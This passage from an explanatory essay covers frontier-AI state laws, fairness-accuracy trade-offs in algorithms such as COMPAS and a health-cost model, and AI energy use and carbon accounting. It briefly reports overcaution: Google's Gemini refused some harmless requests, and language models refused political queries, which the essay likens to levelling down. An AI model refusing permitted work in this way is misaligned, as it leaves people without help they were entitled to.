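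By October 2011 the government had split the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and money. The safety inspectors no longer had to answer for lost revenue. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. An AI regulator would likewise need skilled staff as well as independence, and most people who can test a frontier model work for the AI companies.

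### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 turn some of the AI companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. American states have so far chosen this milder course over deciding which models may be released. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

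| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

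Under SB 53 a company must also follow the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise can now lead to a fine. But the company still writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic made its February 2026 revision when the law was already in force. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the legal requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them.

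Independent audits could matter more than the fines. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, but its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which even the smallest of these companies takes in in less than a day. An auditor could check whether a company kept to its own limits, which outsiders couldn't do in the case of GPT-6.1.

Critics object that such laws slow innovation, burden small companies and drive development abroad. New York's revenue threshold addresses much of the concern about small companies. The laws impose publishing, reporting and auditing duties but let the company decide how safe a model must be. Complying takes staff time, but it needn't delay a launch. The objection about speed is stronger against the kind of approval before release that Jackson has in mind, because delay is partly the purpose. The question then is whether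 preventing accidents is worth the delay.

OpenAI supports all three laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs also asks Congress for mandatory national requirements. He wants them to apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, to avoid entrenching those laboratories or pushing innovation overseas. He writes that a company should meet certain safety bars even if doing so slows it down.

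A company that adopts such a rule alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. A rule that binds every competitor puts each of them at less of a disadvantage, because none can gain from another's restraint. State and national laws bind only the companies they cover, and Lehane accepts that compatible international standards will also be necessary.

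## Fairness and accuracy: when the conflict is real

Making a model fairer sometimes requires giving up some accuracy, whatever method is used. Many people assume this is always so, but an apparent conflict can also come from predicting the wrong thing, or from a method that closes the gap between two groups by harming one of them. A developer who mistakes either of these for a real conflict will give up accuracy unnecessarily.

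### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients with a risk score in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

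At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm did not use race. It used a patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how much care they would need, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including barriers that keep poorer people from seeing a doctor and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

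The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so someone who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

The team then trained three new algorithms on the same data, each with a different target. The table covers the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

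| Trained to predict | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The programme exists to manage illness, and when accuracy is measured by illness, the last algorithm in the table is both the fairest and the most accurate. Measuring accuracy by cost instead produces a trade-off, because between the first row and the last, the share of Black patients nearly doubles but the share of costs falls by about a quarter.

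The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm would have to predict, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

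The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

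A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy because it depends on diagnoses. People get fewer diagnoses when they see doctors less often, so even the new target may understate what some Black patients need.

### Two groups of 100 people

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Both statements were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why they could be.

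Two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 100 people each. The *base rate*, the share who will reoffend, is 50% in A and 20% in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who will reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20% | 5% |

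A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as someone like that in group B. Chouldechova gives the formula behind this:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

where p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who will reoffend and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If v and m are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

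The developer could equalise the last row by flagging 16 non-reoffenders in group B instead of 4. But then half of group B's flags would be wrong, compared with a fifth of group A's, and a judge who knew this would have reason to treat a flag differently depending on the group.

How much the imbalance matters depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, group A's non-reoffenders will serve 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months more on average than group B's. If it leads to an offer of help, the people the tool misses have more reason to complain.

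Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They require *calibration*, which means that in each group, 30% of the people who score 30% will reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also require the two groups to have the same average score among reoffenders, and the same average score among non-reoffenders.

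The example shows why these requirements clash. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of people in the group who will reoffend. Call the average score x for reoffenders and y for everyone else. Then

- group A: 50x + 50y = 50, so x + y = 1
- group B: 20x + 80y = 20, so x + 4y = 1

The only solution is y = 0 and x = 1, so the tool must give every reoffender 100% and everyone else zero. Perfect prediction is therefore one exception. The other is equal base rates, because the two equations would then be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that there are no other exceptions and that the result holds for human judges as well as software.

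This is a conflict between two ideas of fairness. Another common idea, *demographic parity*, conflicts directly with accuracy because it requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. A perfect tool would flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. To flag 20 in each, it would have to miss 30 reoffenders in group A. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a proof by Zhao and Gordon that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 30 points here.

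These proofs take the base rates as given, but the base rates can be misleading for the same reason that medical costs were. Records of reoffending usually count new arrests, and police watch some groups more closely than others. Better measurement could therefore reduce the conflict, but would remove it only if the true base rates were equal.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Some methods for improving fairness cause losses that no theorem requires. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes *levelling down*, in which a method closes a gap between groups partly by making the better-served group worse off in ways that help no one else. The paper imagines a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The table adds invented numbers to this example, for 100 white and 100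 Black patients who will develop the disease.

| | White patients identified | Black patients identified | Gap | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| After more Black patients get a high-risk label | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| After fewer white patients get one as well | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

In the second row, the developer relabels borderline Black patients as high risk. This causes more false alarms but catches ten more cancers. In the third row, the developer also relabels borderline white patients as low risk. Ten of them lose their warning and no Black patient gains anything. Still, anyone who looks only at the gap will think this version is best.

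Fairness software tends to produce the third row because it looks for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing the labels of borderline patients reduces accuracy only slightly, since those predictions were uncertain anyway. Bringing Black patients all the way up to 90 would mean changing more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy further. The software therefore settles on a figure between the two groups' original ones, even in medicine, where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

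Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each, the gap between groups closed because results rose for the worse-served group and fell for the better-served group. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the loss was avoidable. Developers usually report only the difference between groups, which isn't enough to show whether it was. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group.

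They propose replacing the demand for equality with a minimum rate that the tool must reach for every group. With a minimum of 80, the second row already passes, so the developer has no reason to change the white patients' labels. Max-min training, which optimises results for whichever group is worst off, gives no reason to change them either. A higher minimum means more false alarms.

### Gemini's pictures of people

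In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024).

A Google executive gave the company's explanation in a blog post, Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google has users worldwide, so it wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people. It tuned the feature to do this but did not allow for requests where a range would clearly be wrong. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

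Variety and accuracy hardly conflict here. A request for someone walking a dog leaves open who the person is, so variety costs no accuracy. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" states the person's race, and a request for Vikings implies it through the historical setting. A developer could achieve both aims by rewarding variety only where the request leaves room for it, just as the length reward in the maths experiments worked better when only correct answers could earn it. This takes some skill, because the model has to work out what a request implies. Raghavan did not describe the tuning or the tests before launch, so outsiders can't tell how hard Google tried.

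### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured what fairness costs when a developer plans for it. They studied four cases in which an organisation can help only some of the people who need it:

- Johnson County in Kansas could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
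- San José in California could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador wanted to support the students most likely to drop out, and the study chose 10,000 in one region.
- A hypothetical programme could help 1,000 school projects that might fail to raise enough money on the website DonorsChoose.

Accuracy here means *precision*, the share of selected cases that turned out to have the problem. The fairness metric is *recall*, the share of each group's real cases that the programme reached. Before any correction, recall in the Kansas case was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else. In El Salvador, the gap in recall between students who were old for their year and other students was as high as 250%.

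The team then gave each group its own cut-off score. They set the cut-offs to equalise recall on past data while keeping the list the same length, then tested them on later data. The gaps in recall shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases. In Kansas, recall had been 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people over the years, and the new cut-offs made the two nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the population studied, varied more.

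A fairness correction can have little effect on precision because people just above and just below a cut-off tend to have similar risks. If the correction replaces 50 of the 500 people on a list, and those who leave had a 45% chance of having the problem while those who join have a 40% chance, the list loses an average of 2.5 real cases, or half a percentage point of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this similarity in risk as a likely explanation for the small loss but did not test it. They expect larger losses where a programme has room for many more people, or where the data predict much less well for one group than for another.

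This method lowers recall for the better-served group, but that isn't levelling down, because the list has a fixed length and each place one person loses goes to someone else.

All four cases involve offering help or protection, where the main harm is failing to reach someone in need. The same team thinks wrongful selection matters more when a tool leads to punishment, such as refusing bail. They did not test demographic parity, where some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if base rates differ. They also left open whether it would be legal to use different cut-offs for different races.

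### Reading a trade-off curve

Developers often plot accuracy against a fairness metric and ask how much of one to give up for the other. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that people read too much into such curves. A fairness requirement leaves a developer with fewer models to choose from, so the most accurate of those can't be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. But it can come very close, because many models are often about equally accurate and some of them may meet the requirement.

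Even when the curve slopes, it shows only a conflict between two metrics. That amounts to a conflict between accuracy and fairness themselves only if both metrics measure what matters, which was not true of the health-cost algorithm, and if the model's output is the final decision. When a doctor uses the output to make the decision, a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes the doctor can recognise may lead to better decisions.

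Finally, the curve shows results at one moment. Fazelpour gives the example of a lender that equalises approval rates by lending to people who can't repay. This gives up accuracy for fairness, but the defaults damage the borrowers' credit and can widen the gap between the groups.

These are good reasons to investigate a trade-off before accepting it, but a developer can't assume that the wider view will always make it look less severe. The doctors in the health programme hardly reduced its bias, and the lending example makes fairness look harder to achieve. Fazelpour accepts that a wider view often reveals new trade-offs. The impossibility proofs also still apply, however people and software divide the work of scoring.

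### Keeping metrics that contradict each other

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep all their fairness metrics even when the metrics can't all hold at once. Different people mean different things by fairness, so dropping a metric can exclude somebody's view, and several partial measures capture more of a complicated idea than one does. They would let a model miss each metric by a small, stated tolerance. They cite Bell and others, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that came close to satisfying several incompatible metrics.

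Whether a tool can stay within a tolerance depends on how close the groups' base rates are. Suppose a developer allows the share of non-reoffenders flagged to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. With base rates of 25% and 20%, and the other rates as in the earlier table, the tool would flag 6.7% and 5% of non-reoffenders, so it passes. With base rates of 50% and 20%, it would flag 20% and 5%, so it fails. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version for calibrated scores, showing that a tool can nearly meet all three of their requirements only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

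A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to game. If the tool flags so few people that it catches only 10% of reoffenders, it flags 2.5% of group A's non-reoffenders and 0.6% of group B's. The gap is within the tolerance, but group A's rate is still four times as high and the tool is nearly useless.

Dai and Xiao also argue that training on conflicting objectives makes a model more reliable, because it can't exploit the quirks of a single metric. In a medical-imaging study they cite, a privacy requirement lowered a standard accuracy score by 2% on the original test data but raised it by 5% at outside hospitals. The benefit is real but may not depend on conflict, since ordinary precautions against overfitting worked as well as methods designed to handle conflicting objectives in Kurin and colleagues' tests. Adding metrics also doesn't protect an attribute that none of them measures.

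The argument for using several metrics is much stronger for evaluation than for training. In the health programme, one metric showed that the scores predicted cost equally well for both races, and another showed that they did not predict illness equally well. Someone who saw both would have found the problem. But a developer who trained a model to satisfy both would have given weight to the cost metric, which should have had none as a measure of need. Dai and Xiao suggest publishing a sheet that states what each metric measures and whose values it reflects, which would help people notice such a metric.

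Language models raise similar problems. Dai and Xiao report that Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested ways of approximating political neutrality in nine language models, using 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer scored perfectly on safety but poorly on usefulness. Presenting several reasonable views scored well on fairness but risked giving people too much information. Refusal resembles levelling down, since it treats all political sides equally by helping none.

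A language model can become less biased without becoming less capable, as Anthropic's model trained on the public's principles showed. But that model was slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions. A developer who counts both low bias and political representativeness as fairness would have to decide which matters more for a chatbot. Measuring before training how often the two favour different answers would at least warn the developer of this choice.

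## Energy use: efficiency per task against total consumption

An AI company's energy use per query can fall in the same year that its total energy use rises. Suppose an assistant uses 3 watt-hours per query and answers a million queries a day, for a total of 3,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A year later, engineers have cut the energy per query tenfold, but people send twenty times as many queries. Total use has doubled to 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day.

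*Efficiency* means energy per unit of work, such as a query or a dollar of revenue. *Total use* is energy per query multiplied by the number of queries, and it determines how much electricity the grid has to supply.

The real figures look much like the example. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet in 2025 electricity use rose by 17% across all data centres and by 50% in those focused on AI. If the kinds of task had stayed the same, a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in electricity use would mean about fifteen times as many tasks. Major providers reported only three times as many users, so more energy-intensive tasks probably account for much of the difference. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as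 much energy as a simple text answer.

### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. This is the *rebound effect*. Suppose engineers halve the energy per query and the lower cost leads people to send 40% more queries. Total energy use falls to 70% of its old level instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels two fifths of the expected saving. If the number of queries more than doubles, total energy use rises.

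Not all growth in use is rebound. In the first example, queries might have risen fivefold even without the efficiency gain. Total use would then have reached 15,000 kilowatt-hours, so the engineers saved 9,000 even though the total doubled. If queries would otherwise have stayed at a million, the engineers' work caused the whole increase. Nobody can observe how many queries people would have sent at the old cost, so a rising total isn't enough to work out how large the rebound was.

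When electricity is scarce, efficiency gains can fail to reduce total consumption at all. If a data centre already uses all of its 100-megawatt connection and engineers halve the energy per query, it will still use 100 megawatts and will answer twice as many queries. OpenAI was in roughly this position when demand for Astra exceeded its capacity.

### Google's figure for one prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity used to answer text prompts in Google's Gemini app. They identified every model that served the app, including small ones that route prompts, and recorded the power drawn by the machines running them. They added the energy used by idle reserve machines and by overheads such as cooling, then divided the total by the number of prompts.

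| Part of the system | Watt-hours per median prompt, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The total energy for a median prompt would run a television for about nine seconds. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Better models contributed a 23-fold gain, and keeping machines busier contributed a 1.4-fold gain. They don't break down the 23-fold gain, so it's unclear how much came from sending prompts to smaller models.

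The figure excludes model training, networks outside Google's data centres, and users' devices. It covers only text prompts, not pictures or video. The accompanying water figure, 0.26 millilitres, covers cooling at data centres but not the water that power stations use.

The choice of a median matters most for estimating total energy use, because the median can stay the same while the total rises. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that handles the median prompt, and reports that model's average. Suppose 60 of every 100 prompts go to a small model at 0.2 watt-hours each and 40 go to a large one at 1 watt-hour each. The median is 0.2. If the large model's prompts turn into agent tasks that use 100 watt-hours each, the median is still 0.2, but the mean rises from 0.52 to about 40.

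Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme prompts can distort a mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt's energy use, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give the total. Simple prompts also seem to account for a small share of the energy used by Google's data centres. Ten billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 2% of the 42 TWh the data centres used in 2025.

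### Counting carbon by location or by contract

Companies report the emissions from the electricity they buy in two ways. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The *market-based* method is based on what the company has contracted to buy, including certificates that each represent a certain amount of clean electricity.

Suppose a company uses 100 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40 tonnes. If it buys certificates from a wind farm for 90 megawatt-hours, its market-based emissions are 4 tonnes. If the wind farm would have produced the same power anyway, the purchase hasn't changed what goes into the atmosphere. But a long-term contract can help a developer finance a new wind farm, and the buyer gets no credit for that under the location-based method.

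Google's per-prompt carbon figure is market-based. In 2024, Google's electricity produced 94 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour by that method and 345 by the location-based method. With the location-based number, the median prompt would cause about 0.09 grams of emissions instead of 0.03.

The gap is larger in the company's totals. The table uses Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's electricity total comes from New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*.

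| | Google/Alphabet, 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| Emissions from purchased energy, by location (million tonnes) | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| The same, market-based (million tonnes) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Supply chain and other indirect emissions (million tonnes) | 15.9 | 18.2 |

Google's sustainability chief, Brandt (2026), writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that operational emissions fell by 2% while electricity demand rose by 37%, and calls this proof that growth doesn't have to raise emissions. The 2% figure is market-based and excludes the supply chain, where emissions rose by 25% as Google bought more AI hardware. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that overall emissions rose by 18%, the largest annual increase Google has disclosed.

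Google bought enough renewable electricity to match its use over the whole year, but solar power bought for midday doesn't run a data centre at midnight. The carbon-free share of its data centres' electricity fell from 66% to 65%, and was only 13% in the Asia-Pacific region, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

Microsoft's market-based emissions from purchased energy rose more than tenfold in a year, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose by 21%. Most of the market-based increase came from a change in purchasing. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped using short-term certificates, which had reduced its reported footprint without necessarily adding clean electricity to the grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid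 carbon-heavy AI expansions*. Microsoft says it wants to put the money into new supply. If it does, the decision may be better for the climate even though it made the metric much worse. A manager whose bonus depended on the metric would have kept buying the certificates.

### How far total use could grow

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In that projection, use by AI-focused data centres triples while use by all data centres doubles, so the AI-focused share grows by about half. The IEA's November outlook puts 2030 use at roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

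The IEA also expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If their electricity use doubles over the same period, their emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15%. However, the IEA's earlier projection was that data centres would cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

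Energy use could grow faster if companies could build data centres faster. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging. Some American developers are building gas power plants on site to avoid waiting for the grid, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of this capacity could be supplying data centres by 2030. Unlike efficiency, shortages limit total use, but only until suppliers catch up, and the IEA thinks growth could be higher after 2030.

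### Energy ratings for models

*Green AI* (Schwartz et al., 2019) proposed that researchers report efficiency alongside accuracy, so that a slightly better score achieved with far more computing wouldn't automatically count as progress. It favoured measuring efficiency by the number of arithmetic operations a model performs, which doesn't depend on the hardware.

Newer projects measure energy directly. AI Energy Score runs models on the same type of chip and gives them star ratings. It sends one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but wastes capacity that a real service would fill with other users' requests. ML.ENERGY groups requests, more as a real service would. For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Elsworth and colleagues found that two measurement approaches gave about 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt, a sixfold difference.

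The big developers have mostly published figures they designed themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what the figure covered. The French company Mistral published a full life-cycle assessment, but reported the results in grams of carbon dioxide and millilitres of water. In mid-2026 Google was still quoting its comparison of May 2024 with May 2025, with a note that the figure will change as models and users' habits change. The IEA is still asking for more systematic disclosure.

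It would be hard to show that ratings affect design, because developers already want to save electricity to cut costs. A rating could still lead them to focus on whatever it measures. AI Energy Score mainly measures the energy used by AI chips, while 42% of the energy in Google's figure was used elsewhere, so reducing idle time or cooling would not earn a model more stars. The stars also compare models with each other, so a whole generation of models could use more energy without any of them losing a star.

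### When saving energy also saves money

Developers can often improve efficiency without giving up capability. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each query activates only a small part of the network, which Elsworth and colleagues say can cut computation by a factor of 10 to 100. In *distillation*, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, then use the smaller model for most queries. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than generating each one with the large model. All three methods make answers cheaper to produce, so a company would use them even without a climate target.

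Commercial and environmental interests diverge when using more energy improves the product. A model that reasons for longer may solve a harder problem, and customers will pay for that. The two interests also diverge over the source of electricity, because a gas plant that is ready this year can earn more than a cleaner connection that takes five years. Energy costs give a company a reason to use less energy per answer, but not to limit how many answers it sells.

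### Savings in the rest of the economy

AI could also prevent more emissions elsewhere than it causes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035. That is 3% of the world's final energy consumption and several times what data centres are likely to use.

The estimate depends on companies and governments overcoming barriers such as a lack of digital skills and data. So far, AI's energy use has grown faster than their adoption of these applications, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. AI could also speed up economic growth, which the IEA thinks would raise energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, about as much as the potential saving.

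Google calculates that nine of its products, including smart thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times its own. That ratio uses a narrower count of the company's emissions than the table above. Against Alphabet's full footprint, with electricity counted by location, the ratio is about 1.3. The 41 million tonnes also depends on an estimate of what drivers and householders would otherwise have done. The savings from thermostats don't justify building a data centre to generate video, because Google could offer the thermostats without building the data centre.

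### Why a better ratio does not limit a total

Microsoft's accounts show that its emissions per million dollars of revenue fell by 18% between its 2020 and 2025 financial years, from 91 to 75 tonnes. Revenue almost doubled over the same period, so total emissions rose by 62%, from 13.1 to 21.1 million tonnes. To keep the total level, Microsoft would have had to cut emissions to 46 tonnes per million dollars, and each further increase in revenue would require another cut.

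Both companies' main climate targets are for total emissions. Google wants to cut its emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030, but ESG Dive reports that they were 81% above that level in 2025. Google would now have to cut them by 72% in five years. Brandt calls the company's climate goals intentionally aspirational and says reaching them is getting harder. Microsoft has promised to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. Its sustainability chief would not directly confirm that it is on track, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), although the company's report repeats the goal.

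A target for a total can still fail if a company keeps building data centres when it is not on track to meet the target, as both companies have done. To make the target binding, a company could set a yearly carbon budget and open a new data centre only if the centre's emissions fitted within it. Greater efficiency would then let the company offer more AI within the same limit, but it would sometimes have to turn customers away.
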